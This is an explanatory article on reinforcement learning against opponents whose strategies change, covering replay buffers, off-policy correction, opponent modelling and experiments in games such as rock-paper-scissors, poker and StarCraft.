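# Off-policy and on-policy learning against opponents whose strategy changes

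## What are on-policy learning, off-policy learning and opponent modelling?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. An agent learns on-policy if it learns only from games it has just played with its current strategy. It learns off-policy if it also learns from a store of older games. Opponent modelling is the part of a game-playing agent that represents the other player, such as what that player will do next, what they want or what type of player they are. These subjects are related when the opponent changes strategy, because games stored before the change don't show how the opponent plays now.

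### States, actions and values

At each step the agent is in some state (such as the position on a board or the image on a screen), picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. In many games the reward is zero until the end, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent's policy, or strategy, gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of rewards from some step to the end of the game, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

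The standard theory also assumes that the problem is stationary, meaning that "the transition probabilities and rewards remain constant over time" (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022, *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). This holds for a maze but not for a human opponent.

Q-learning estimates the action values of the best possible policy. After each transition from s to s′ it applies the update

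$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where η is a step size. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a new target, which adds the reward just received to the best value the agent currently expects from the next state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end and γ = 0.9. The first success sets the value of stepping forward from the last square to 1. In the next episode the middle square gets 0.9, and in the one after that the first square gets 0.81, so that value spreads backwards from the reward.

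SARSA is closely related to Q-learning, but it replaces the maximum over next actions with Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent's own policy picks next. It is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent is using, including the effect of exploratory mistakes. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns about the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Its transitions can therefore come from any source, including old versions of the agent or the logs of an unrelated system. Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values if the environment is stationary, the values are stored in a table, the step size shrinks suitably, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

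### DQN and the replay buffer

A table is hopeless when the states are images. The deep Q-network, or DQN, puts a neural network in its place. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven Atari games from the screen alone, and it beat earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. Training repeats five steps:

1. Act. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except that with probability ε it moves at random. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
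2. Store the transition. The tuple (s, a, r, s′) goes into the replay buffer, where new entries eventually overwrite the oldest. This buffer held the latest million frames of a ten-million-frame run.
3. Sample a batch. The algorithm draws 32 transitions at random from the buffer.
4. Compute the target for each, y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′), or simply y = r if the game ended there.
5. Update. One gradient step on the network's weights shrinks the squared error (y − Q(s,a))².

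The network being updated also produces the targets, which makes training unstable. The 2015 version of DQN therefore computes y from a frozen copy, the target network, and refreshes the copy only occasionally.

Replay is older than DQN; *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits it to Lin in 1992. Its most obvious benefit is that one transition can be used in many updates. Drawing transitions at random also breaks correlations by mixing many situations in each batch. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a batch of neighbouring frames carries little information and gives noisy updates. Mnih and colleagues add that replay damps a feedback loop between the agent's policy and its training data, because it averages over many past policies. If the best-looking action is currently "move left", an agent that trains only on fresh data sees mostly the left side of the screen, and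 when its preference flips, the data flip too.

Old transitions can be reused because the game itself does not change. A transition recorded hours ago by a weaker version of the agent is still a correct sample of how the game responds to action a in state s. It also doesn't matter what that version did next, because the maximum in the target removes the dependence on the policy that collected the data (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*). This holds even in Atari Pong, where the opponent is a fixed routine. If the opponent learns, however, the buffer fills with responses that the agent will not meet again.

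Off-policy learning can also fail in a fixed environment. Murphy gives a classic example with seven states in which every reward is zero and setting all the weights to zero would give the correct values. Yet the weights grow without bound when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. This instability can arise when a learner combines approximate values, targets built from its own estimates, and off-policy data. It does not depend on having an opponent, so a DQN agent that fails in a two-player game may be failing because of this instability, because its opponent's strategy changes, or both.

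### The policy gradient

Policy gradient methods skip the detour through action values and adjust the policy directly. In its basic form the rule is

$$\nabla J(\pi) \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi}\Big[\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)\,\sum_{i=t}^{N} r_i\Big]$$

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and the sum is the return from step t, when the agent took action a, to the final step N. In practice the agent plays some games and then raises or lowers the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. The method is noisy, and only averaging over many games separates good actions from bad ones. In a chess example from Jaeger and Geiger, a policy plays a perfect opening, blunders in the middle game and loses, and the update penalises the opening moves along with the blunder.

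The basic algorithm needs fresh data because the average is over the states and actions that the current policy produces, as the subscript indicates. After an update, the policy reaches different states, picks actions at different rates and earns different returns from them, so games played before the update are a sample from the wrong distribution. The algorithm therefore discards its data after every update and plays new games.

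A partial remedy is to multiply each old sample by an importance weight, the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability when the data were recorded. Jaeger and Geiger have reservations about this because the ratio can become huge or tiny, and the recorded return still depends on how the old policy finished the game. They find that it allows a couple of extra gradient steps per batch, which is roughly how PPO, a popular on-policy method, uses it.

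### Whose policy?

Here, π is the policy under training and π_β is the behaviour policy, which chose the actions in the data. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ. Both are the learner's policies, so the distinction doesn't depend on whether the opponent has changed. This is easy to forget because "old data" suggests that both the learner and the opponent have changed since the data was collected.

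The opponent enters through the environment. Murphy writes the transition probabilities that player i experiences as

$$\mathcal{T}_i(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}) \prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)$$

where 𝒯 stands for the rules of the game, a₋ᵢ for the other players' actions and π_j for their policies. The rules never change. But if any π_j changes, so does 𝒯ᵢ, and from where player i sits the world has become non-stationary.

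Data are stale if they were produced by an opponent policy that is no longer in use, whether or not they are on-policy. Suppose a learner keeps one policy for a thousand games while its opponent drifts from aggressive to cautious play. Every game is on-policy, but the early ones are stale. If instead the opponent never changes and the learner revises its own policy a hundred times, almost the whole buffer is off-policy, but every transition in it is still accurate. On-policy methods do limit staleness because they soon discard data, but they discard it to keep the training data consistent with the learner's own current policy.

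### Games, equilibria and hidden information

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. Against an opponent who plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, paper averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points per round, rock averages 0 and scissors −0.4. The best response to an opponent's policy is the policy that scores highest against it on average, which here is to play paper every time.

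A player who always plays paper loses every round to scissors. Exploitability measures this risk as the average amount a worst-case opponent can win per round against a policy. It is 1 for constant paper, 0.4 for the rock-lover, and 0 for a player who picks each action a third of the time. When both players choose each action a third of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the game. However, a player who uses this strategy wins nothing on average from any opponent, including the rock-lover. An agent that models its opponent gives up some safety for a chance to win an average of 0.4 per round from the rock-lover.

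The two families of algorithm also differ in the strategies they can play in rock-paper-scissors. Apart from random exploration, DQN always takes the action with the highest value, so it can only play a pure strategy, and every pure strategy has an exploitability of 1. A policy gradient method outputs probabilities, so it can in principle learn to play each move a third of the time, though it may not do so in practice.

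Rock-paper-scissors is an imperfect-information game because the players move at the same time. More familiar examples have hidden cards. In Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with a jack, a queen and a king, two players each put in one chip, get one card, and may then bet one more chip. A player's information state is everything the player has observed and done so far, for instance "I hold the queen, I checked, the other player bet". In that state, the opponent may hold the jack or the king. Folding loses 1 chip, and calling wins or loses 2. If the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a fraction b of the time, calling earns 2(b − 1)/(1 + b) chips on average, which is better than folding when b is above one third.

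So the right action in the same information state depends on the opponent's bluffing habits, even though the opponent has no moves left. In chess, an opponent's policy matters only for predicting future moves, but in poker it also affects what the agent can infer about the hidden card from past moves. A wrong model of the opponent therefore distorts both the agent's estimate of the hidden card and its predictions.

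### Explicit and implicit opponent models

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) gives the broadest definition of a model, as a function that takes part of the observed history of play and returns a prediction about the other agent. The prediction may be of the agent's next action, its goal or plan, or its type, such as "aggressive" or "defensive". An agent can use predicted actions in its planning, or use a predicted type to select a counter-strategy prepared in advance. A person can read the prediction directly from such a model, which identifies it as explicit.

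An implicit model builds knowledge of the opponent into another part of the agent, without producing such a prediction. That part could be a value network that takes features of the opponent's play as an extra input, or a memory of recent moves that shapes the agent's response. Albrecht and Stone also count agents that hold a set of ready-made policies and learn which one performs best. Each policy suits some kind of opponent, and the agent never has to identify which kind it is facing. This has worked in variants of poker. In their view, the advantage of explicit models is that they can be inspected and shared between different planners, while the advantage of implicit models is that they combine the modelling with the decision it serves.

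The distinction between explicit and implicit opponent modelling is blurred. Murphy describes a design in which one network compresses the history into a short vector, a second predicts the other players' actions from that vector, and the policy receives the vector as an additional input. The training is explicit, but the policy uses only the vector, not the predictions. Authors also define the categories differently. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) classifies networks that encode an opponent's behaviour as a vector under explicit modelling. It uses "implicit" mainly for methods that see the other agents' information during training but not during play, and objects that the resulting agents have no explicit mechanism for adapting to an unfamiliar opponent. This objection is fair for those methods, but has less force against a network with a memory of the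 current match, which can at least respond to what it observes. The paper also argues that explicit models are difficult to learn because the agent must map a long history to an entire policy, and both are high-dimensional.

Hidden information makes explicit modelling even harder, since a poker player who folds usually does not show their cards. In 2017, Albrecht and Stone listed reconstructing a policy from partial observations among their open problems. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) has since presented two methods for it, OISR and SLME. Given enough exploration, OISR's model becomes, in the limit, indistinguishable from the opponent's real strategy in everything the agent can observe. The same holds for SLME if its family of models can represent the opponent. Both guarantees assume that the opponent's strategy stays fixed.

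### When does the opponent change?

Opponents can change on three timescales, and a method built for one may be useless on another.

A player may change strategy within a match, like a poker player who turns cautious after losing a large pot. Whether a strategy has changed depends partly on the definition. Tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the other player's last move, can produce different actions from round to round while the rule stays constant. It is a fixed opponent for an agent that takes the history into account, but looks erratic to one that doesn't.

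When strategies change only between matches, the agent faces either a new opponent or an old one with a new strategy, and that strategy stays fixed until the match ends. The agent still has to adapt during play, but only because it does not know at the start which strategy it is facing.

During training, the opponent changes because it is also learning. This always happens in self-play, where an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, if the copy favours rock, the agent learns to play paper, the copy then learns to play scissors, and the two may keep cycling without ever approaching an even mix of the three moves. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a moving learning target and sorts algorithms by how they handle it. Some ignore the change and treat it as noise. Others forget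 old data, prepare for a chosen set of target opponents, learn a model of the opponent, or reason about an opponent who is also modelling them.

The main methods divide among the timescales as follows.

| Method | Approach | Change it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights and other repairs to the replay buffer | Correct, label or drop stale data | During training |
| PPO and other on-policy methods | Learn from recent games only | During training |
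| Fictitious play and its neural version, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the league of the StarCraft agent AlphaStar | Train against an average or a population of past policies | During training; the variety also helps between matches |
| Networks with opponent features or memory, beliefs over opponent types | Work out from play who the opponent is | Between matches |
| Switch detection, extra weight on recent moves | Notice when the current model stops fitting | Within a match |
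| Learning-aware methods | Anticipate the opponent's next update | During training, or in a long series against a learner |

A method that models its opponent may still not handle one who changes strategy during an episode. In 2016 He and colleagues published a network that takes in features of the opponent's behaviour, but Albrecht and Stone note that it allows the opponent to change only between episodes. They considered change within an interaction "notoriously difficult" because nothing constrains what another agent may do in future. Most of the methods they found that allowed for such change made the problem tractable by assuming, for example, that the opponent eventually settles down or only switches among a few fixed strategies.

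## Why does a replay buffer mislead a learner whose opponent changes?

Q-learning can reuse transitions recorded by an older version of the learner, but generally not those recorded against an older version of the opponent, because the two players' policies have different roles in the equation that Q-learning tries to solve.

### The opponent is part of the transition rule

With a single opponent, who plays action b in state s with probability opp(b|s), Murphy's formula for the transitions that one player experiences becomes

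$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \text{opp}(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

Here P(s′|s,a,b) stands for the fixed rules of the game. The learner stores (s, a, r, s′) without b, so its data show only the average on the left, which shifts whenever opp does. The expected reward is an average over b in the same way. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put both averages into the equation that the optimal action values satisfy:

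$$Q(s,a)=\sum_b \text{opp}(b\mid s)\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

It was written for teammates but applies equally to an opponent. Only the opp part changes as the other player learns.

The learner's own policy does not appear in the equation. Q(s,a) is the value given that the learner plays a, so how often it used to play a affects only the number of samples, and the maximum accounts for its later actions. The equation has no similar correction for the opponent's action b. The learner averages over the opponent's actions by averaging over its samples, and old samples contain those actions in their old proportions. Even a fixed policy's expected return changes when the opponent updates, which is why, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* notes, the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer hold.

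It is possible to work out what the learner converges to instead. Training moves each estimate towards the average target among the stored transitions for that state and action. Suppose the opponent used policies opp₁, opp₂ and so on while the buffer filled, and let w_k(s,a) be the share of those transitions recorded against opp_k. The learner then gets the right values for a game against

$$\overline{\text{opp}}(b\mid s,a)=\sum_k w_k(s,a)\,\text{opp}_k(b\mid s)$$

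This is a blend of past opponents, and it may not resemble any of them.

The blend also depends on the learner's action, a. If the learner favoured one action in early games and another in later ones, the blended opponent seems to respond to the learner's choice, even in a game where both players move at once. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes how this might happen in Battleship. A model trained on past games could predict the position of the enemy fleet from the learner's own layout, only because certain layouts happened to coincide in the data. The first hit or miss that contradicted the prediction would then invalidate any plans based on it.

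A learner that can't see the opponent's actions can't tell a new strategy from a new set of rules. One paper calls this general problem "policy-physics entanglement". In its test on a version of rock-paper-scissors with some payoffs doubled, a model that saw both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while the error of a model that saw only its own player's actions rose above its level before training. Storing the opponent's action b solves part of the problem, and in rock-paper-scissors nine transitions are enough to learn the whole game. But the learner still needs to know how often the opponent plays each b now, and old games can't provide that.

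In longer games, even fresh transitions can have stale targets. The target includes max Q(s′,a′), which the learner estimated from other transitions. If the opponent has changed only its endgame, the target for an opening transition recorded a minute ago is still based on the value of the old endgame. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists this dependence of the target on other players' actions as a separate problem from outdated samples. The learner has to play enough new endgames to correct their values, and those corrections then have to spread back to the opening, so discarding old opening transitions doesn't solve the problem.

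### How long does the learner take to react?

A round of rock-paper-scissors ends after one move, so no later states affect an action's value and the example shows the effect of the buffer alone. Suppose an opponent plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each, then switches to playing paper 80% of the time and rock and scissors 10% each. The learner keeps the last 10,000 rounds in its buffer, explores at a constant rate, and estimates each action's value as its average payoff in the buffer. The table shows these estimates, where f is the fraction of the buffer recorded since the switch.

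| Learner's action | True value before | True value after | Estimate from the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7f |
| Paper | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7(1 − f) |
| Scissors | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7(2f − 1) |

Scissors is the best response as soon as the opponent switches, but the learner's estimate for scissors overtakes its estimate for paper only when 2f − 1 is greater than 1 − f, that is, when f is above two thirds. The learner therefore keeps playing paper for about 6,667 rounds. In each of these rounds, except the exploratory ones, it scores 0.7 points less than it would by playing scissors, a total loss of up to about 4,700 points.

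The threshold is two thirds rather than a half because paper used to be worth 1.4 points more than scissors and is now worth only 0.7 less. In general, if the old advantage was g_old and the new disadvantage is g_new, the learner changes its action once f exceeds g_old/(g_old + g_new). The learner therefore takes longest to abandon the actions that used to have the largest advantage.

The delay is also proportional to the size of the buffer. With the million transitions that Mnih and colleagues stored for Atari, the delay would be about 667,000 rounds. If the opponent alternates between the two strategies every 5,000 rounds, a 10,000-round buffer always holds half of each. The estimates stay at 0.35 for paper, 0 for scissors and −0.35 for rock, so the learner plays paper forever. It earns an average of 0.35 per round, half of what it could earn by following the switches.

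Assuming constant exploration understates how long the learner takes to adapt. DQN usually explores less as training goes on, so its samples of the actions it doesn't favour are mostly old. If exploration drops from 30% to 3% when the opponent switches, the learner tries scissors a tenth as often and needs about 9,200 rounds to change.

Removing the buffer shortens the delay but does not eliminate it. A learner that updates a table after every round, with a step size of 0.01 and 10% exploration, would take roughly 2,000 rounds to change its move, because it tries scissors only about once in 30 rounds. Foerster and colleagues argue that Q-learning without replay can cope with other learners if it can track their policies gradually, but that this seems hopeless when a buffer keeps supplying obsolete experience.

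### Old games also misstate what a bet means

As in Kuhn poker, the opponent's policy also affects what its past actions reveal, and a buffer preserves the old meaning. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, and the learner has a middling hand that beats only the weak ones. The opponent always bets with strong hands and bluffs with 10% of weak ones. When the learner sees a bet, the chance that it means strength is

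$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.1}\approx 0.91$$

If the opponent bets 1 chip into a pot of 2, a call risks 1 chip to win 3. Calling loses 0.64 chips on average, so the learner should fold. If the opponent then starts bluffing with half of its weak hands, the share of its bets that come from strong hands falls to 67%, and calling gains 0.33 chips on average.

Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, derive the general rule. An information state s contains every history h, meaning every full sequence of deals and actions, that the learner can't tell apart. The probability of each is

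$$\Pr(h\mid s)=\frac{\eta_{-i}(h)}{\sum_{h'\in s}\eta_{-i}(h')}$$

where η₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent make the choices that lead to h. In the example it is 0.5 × 1 for the strong hand and 0.5 × 0.1 for the weak one. The learner's own choices cancel out, because a player who remembers its past actions knows that they were the same in every history in s. So the earlier asymmetry appears again. A change in the learner's policy leaves these probabilities alone, while a change in the opponent's policy can shift them all.

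With a buffer of 10,000 hands and constant exploration, the learner would keep folding for about 5,800 hands, until about 58% of the buffer was new. Each bet it folds to in that period costs it a third of a chip. It learns about the new bluffs only from its exploratory calls, since a fold ends the hand. Recording the opponent's action doesn't help, because the learner already sees the bet but doesn't know what proportion of bets are currently bluffs.

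The problem is worse for methods that restart training from the middle of stored games, because the hidden hands at those points occur in the proportions that the old strategies produced. Holeček and Lisý therefore replay only complete games from the first move, and use importance weights to correct for changes in policy. They tested this with RNaD, a policy gradient method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. Replay helped throughout training in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, and in a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. In Goofspiel, a bidding card game, it helped with five cards per player, but mostly early in training.

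In the two largest games Holeček and Lisý tried, results were worse with replay. In Goofspiel with thirteen cards, the estimated exploitability at the end of training was 0.43 with replay and 0.28 without, though the runs without replay varied widely. In Battleship the figures were 1.01 and 0.94, a difference well within the spread between runs. They attribute the worse results to the noise that the importance weights add, which grows with the length of the game and the age of the data. Their experiment therefore measures the harm from correcting stale data more than the harm from leaving it uncorrected.

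### Two faults that look like stale data

Even without old data about a changing opponent, a DQN agent can lose to it because its policy can't randomise or because its value estimates are unstable.

The clearest evidence on randomising predates DQN and comes from Littman (1994), *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Littman trained agents on a soccer game in which two players move simultaneously on a grid of 20 squares. One Q-learning agent trained against a random opponent and another against a second Q-learner. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. Neither policy won a game against its challenger, in roughly 5,500 completed games for the first and 1,200 for the second. Two policies trained with minimax-Q, a variant that optimises against the worst-case opponent and can randomise, won 35% and 37.5% of their games against challengers.

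Stale data can't explain the failure of the agent trained against the random opponent. That agent used a table instead of a neural network, had no replay buffer, and trained against an opponent that never changed. It won 99.4% of its games against that opponent. Littman attributes the failure largely to Q-learning's search for deterministic policies, because a defender in this game can block any deterministic attack forever. A Q-learner that reacted instantly to every switch in the rock-paper-scissors example would have the same weakness.

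This fault is easy to overlook in single-agent problems, where a policy's randomness mostly serves exploration and fades with training. Fan and Farina (2026) point out in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that randomness is generally part of the strategy at an equilibrium of an imperfect-information game.

Value estimates can become unstable even without an opponent, as in the seven-state example described earlier, known as Baird's counterexample. The maximum in the Q-learning target is another source of error. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that Q-learning overestimates values because it uses the highest estimate in place of the highest expected value. Suppose three actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate is 1 unless all three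 are too low, so it averages 0.75. Such ties are common in games with mixed equilibria, because all the actions a player mixes between have the same value against an equilibrium opponent. Double Q-learning reduces the error by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to value it.

Fresher data would not fix either fault, and discarding the buffer can make the estimates less stable. In a StarCraft experiment by Foerster and colleagues, plain replay did better than no replay despite the stale data.

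A researcher can find out which fault is responsible by freezing the opponent and continuing to train the learner. Losses due to stale data should shrink as the buffer refills, but unstable estimates may persist. If the learner then does well against the frozen opponent but loses badly to a new challenger trained against the learner, its policy is exploitable. Without such tests, a poor score is hard to interpret. For example, DQN has done badly in Leduc poker and collapsed in some foraging games, possibly because of more than one fault.

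### When both players learn from buffers

In self-play, each player makes the other's data stale as it adapts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls replay more dangerous with several learners because the buffer holds games between old combinations of policies. In the poker example, the opponent learns to bluff because the learner folds too often. The learner's buffer is still full of hands in which bets meant strength, so it keeps folding for thousands of hands, and the opponent's buffer fills with successful bluffs. When the learner starts calling, the opponent keeps bluffing for a while because its own buffer is now out of date.

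*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the loop with the rock-paper-scissors cycle described earlier. As a simple model of how the buffer affects the timing, suppose each player stores the other's last 10,000 moves and plays the best response to their average. If both buffers start out full of rock, both players choose paper until it makes up two thirds of the buffer, which takes 6,667 rounds. They then play scissors for 6,667 rounds, rock for another 6,667, and so on.

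Over a full cycle of 20,000 rounds, each player uses every move a third of the time, which is the Nash equilibrium. Yet at any moment both play a pure strategy that a third player could beat every time. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that the average policy approached equilibrium in each of the small games where they traced the learning dynamics. Policy gradient methods can cycle too, so cycling doesn't require a replay buffer. Q-learners don't always cycle, and Littman warns that two of them trained together may "lock up", meaning that both stop improving too early.

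Shortening the buffer makes its data less stale but does not stop the cycle. With a buffer of only 100 rounds, the two players in the model would still cycle through their moves in the same order, changing moves about every 67 rounds.

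## Can old games still be used for training?

An old game is still accurate data about the rules, but not about how the opponent plays now. It is still useful for training if the learner can keep the information about the rules and correct or drop the information about the opponent.

Researchers have tried several ways to train on old games, most of which require some knowledge of the opponent's current policy. This is easy to get in self-play, where one program controls both players, but hard to get when someone else controls the opponent. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) states more generally that non-stationarity is more pronounced the less agents know about each other's policies.

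| Repair | What it does with an old game | What the learner must know about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Short buffer | Deletes it | Nothing |
| Importance weights | Counts it more or less heavily | How likely the recorded actions were then, and are now |
| Fingerprint | Labels it with its age | Nothing, if the label tracks the opponent's changes |
| Relabelling | Replaces the opponent's old action with a current one | Its current policy and what it observed |
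| Centralised critic | Adds the opponent's action to the input | Its recorded actions and its current policy |
| Learned world model | Learns the rules from it, then simulates new games | Its recorded actions and observations, and its current policy |

### Shorter buffers

The simplest fix is to delete old games sooner. In early work on multi-agent deep learning, some researchers kept only short buffers of recent experience, and others disabled replay. Foerster and colleagues objected that both approaches use data inefficiently and can make training unstable.

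In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent switches from playing rock 80% of the time to playing paper 80% of the time. The learner changes to scissors only after new rounds fill two thirds of its buffer. Cutting the buffer from 10,000 rounds to 100 reduces the delay from about 6,667 rounds to 67, and the loss from about 4,700 points to 47.

However, a learner that explores 10% of the time plays scissors only about three times in 100 rounds while it favours paper, and about one 100-round buffer in 30 contains no scissors. Even when all 100 rounds are new, the learner's estimate for scissors has a standard error of about 0.35, half of the 0.7-point gap it has to detect. With 10,000 new rounds, the standard error would be 0.035. The best buffer length depends on how often the opponent changes, which the learner rarely knows in advance.

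A learner can also keep old samples but draw them less often. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) presents DEER, which adjusts the sampling priorities of stored transitions as the environment changes. On four simulated robotics tasks with changing conditions, DEER improved off-policy algorithms by 11.54% over the best earlier replay methods. This is weak evidence about opponents, because the conditions in those tasks don't change in response to what the learner does.

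### Weighting old samples

Importance weights usually correct for changes in the learner's own policy. Foerster and colleagues applied them to the other agents' policies instead. Each agent stores the probability with which the others chose their actions, and when it replays the transition, it multiplies the squared error by

$$w=\frac{\text{opp}_{\text{now}}(b\mid s)}{\text{opp}_{\text{then}}(b\mid s)}$$

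After the switch in rock-paper-scissors, the weight is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for old rounds in which the opponent played rock, 8 for paper and 1 for scissors. The weighted average payoff of scissors in the old data is therefore

$$0.8\times 0.125\times(-1)+0.1\times 8\times 1+0.1\times 1\times 0=0.7$$

This is exactly its new value. A learner that knew the opponent's new policy could switch to scissors without playing a new round.

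The drawback is noise. Rounds in which the old opponent played paper make up a tenth of the data but carry four fifths of the weight. A standard way to measure the damage is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise average. As a fraction of the actual number of samples, it is

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}=\frac{1}{\sum_b \text{opp}_{\text{now}}(b)^2/\text{opp}_{\text{then}}(b)}=\frac{1}{0.0125+6.4+0.1}\approx 0.15$$

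So 10,000 old rounds are worth about 1,500 new ones, which is still plenty.

Suppose a game has ten of these decisions, each independent of the others, and the learner has to weight the whole game. The ten weights multiply, and so do the ten fractions, so the effective share falls to 0.15 to the tenth power, or about seven billionths. It would take about 137 million old games to match one new game. This is because the new opponent usually plays paper about eight times in ten, while the old one did so eight or more times in only one game in 2.7 million. The buffer almost certainly contains no games like those the learner is about to play.

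Small changes in the opponent's strategy reduce the effective sample size much less. If the opponent moves from 80% rock and 10% paper to 75% rock and 15% paper, the effective sample size is 97% of the actual number of old samples for one decision and 76% for ten. Weighting therefore works best on recent games, where it is least needed because the opponent has changed little since.

One-step Q-learning avoids the product over decisions because its target extends only one step ahead. But the weight is still a product over all the other agents that acted in that step. If four agents each changed as much as the rock-paper-scissors opponent, the effective share would be about one in 1,800.

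A common remedy is to clip large weights. With a cap of 2, the weight for paper drops from 8 to 2 and the effective share doubles to 31%. But the learner then trains against the wrong opponent, one who plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. It would still choose scissors, but would value it at 0.25 instead of 0.7.

Hidden information causes a different problem. In the earlier poker example, an opponent starts to bluff with 50% of its weak hands instead of 10%, so a bet is now more likely to be a bluff. But when the learner decides whether to call, the opponent has already bet and has no decisions left, so there is no current action to weight. To correct for the change, the learner must give old bluffs a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and old bets with strong hands a weight of 1. It therefore has to know which hand the opponent held and, in a longer game, multiply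 the weights of all the opponent's earlier actions. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step weight is only an approximation when agents can't see the full state, and they consider the remaining terms intractable.

### Labelling data with its age

A learner can take the age of old data into account instead of correcting the data. If Q had the opponent's policy as an input, the values for each policy would stay fixed, and a change of opponent would only change the input. But a neural network policy may have many thousands of weights, which is far too many to use as an input. Foerster and colleagues point out that the learner only needs to handle the policies that occur in its buffer. These form a single path through the space of policies during training, so one or two numbers can show where on the path a sample was recorded.

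The final version of "Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" labels each stored experience with a "fingerprint", the training iteration and exploration rate at the time of recording. The network takes both as extra inputs, so it can learn that the same position was worth less early in training, when the other agents played badly. When the agent acts, the network receives the current values.

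A fingerprint helps only if the network can generalise from one label to another. A table with a separate entry for every label would learn nothing about the new opponent from old rounds, so adding the label would have the same effect as emptying the buffer. A network may learn what holds under every label, such as that being surrounded is bad, and need recent data only to learn the differences. One drawback is that even after the other agents stop changing, the network has to learn that many different labels lead to the same values.

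### The StarCraft experiment

Foerster and colleagues tested both repairs in 2017 on battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with three marines against three and five against five. A separate agent controlled each marine on the learning side and saw only the area around that marine. The agents shared a reward for damaging the enemy, plus a bonus at the end of the battle for their remaining health. Training lasted 2,500 battles, and the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. The researchers tried feed-forward networks, which use only the current observation, and recurrent networks, which also keep a memory of the battle so far.

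Plain replay beat no replay in all four combinations of battle size and network. Without a replay buffer, the networks overfitted to their current behaviour once exploration became rare. When an agent then made an exploratory move, it reached situations whose values it had not updated for a long time. With a buffer, each agent was in effect learning a single response to all past versions of its teammates, but the benefit of more varied data outweighed the confusion this caused.

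Fingerprints greatly improved results with feed-forward networks. With recurrent networks, they helped in the larger battles but not in the smaller ones. The researchers argue that this is because a recurrent network can partly work out a game's age from the game itself, since teammates who move at random must come from early in training. To check this, they fitted a linear model to predict the exploration rate from the recurrent network's memory halfway through a battle. Its predictions were reasonably good even for a network trained without fingerprints.

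Importance weights gave only a slight gain with feed-forward networks and none with recurrent ones, and adding them to fingerprints didn't help further. The weights caused no problems early in training, but as exploration fell, most of them shrank to about the exploration rate or less, so a few samples dominated each update. This happened even though the researchers clipped the weights to between 0.01 and 2 and took a root of each one to offset the product over teammates.

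In this experiment, only the teammates learned. The enemy was the game's built-in AI, set to attack all the time. The teammates all improved on the same schedule, so the exploration rate was a good indication of how well they played. An opponent that is learning to beat the agent may instead cycle through strategies, as in self-play at rock-paper-scissors. The same strategy will then appear under many different iteration numbers, and a network given only the number has no direct way to recognise it. The experiment is good evidence for labelling data from agents that improve steadily, but it doesn't test labels against an opponent that adapts.

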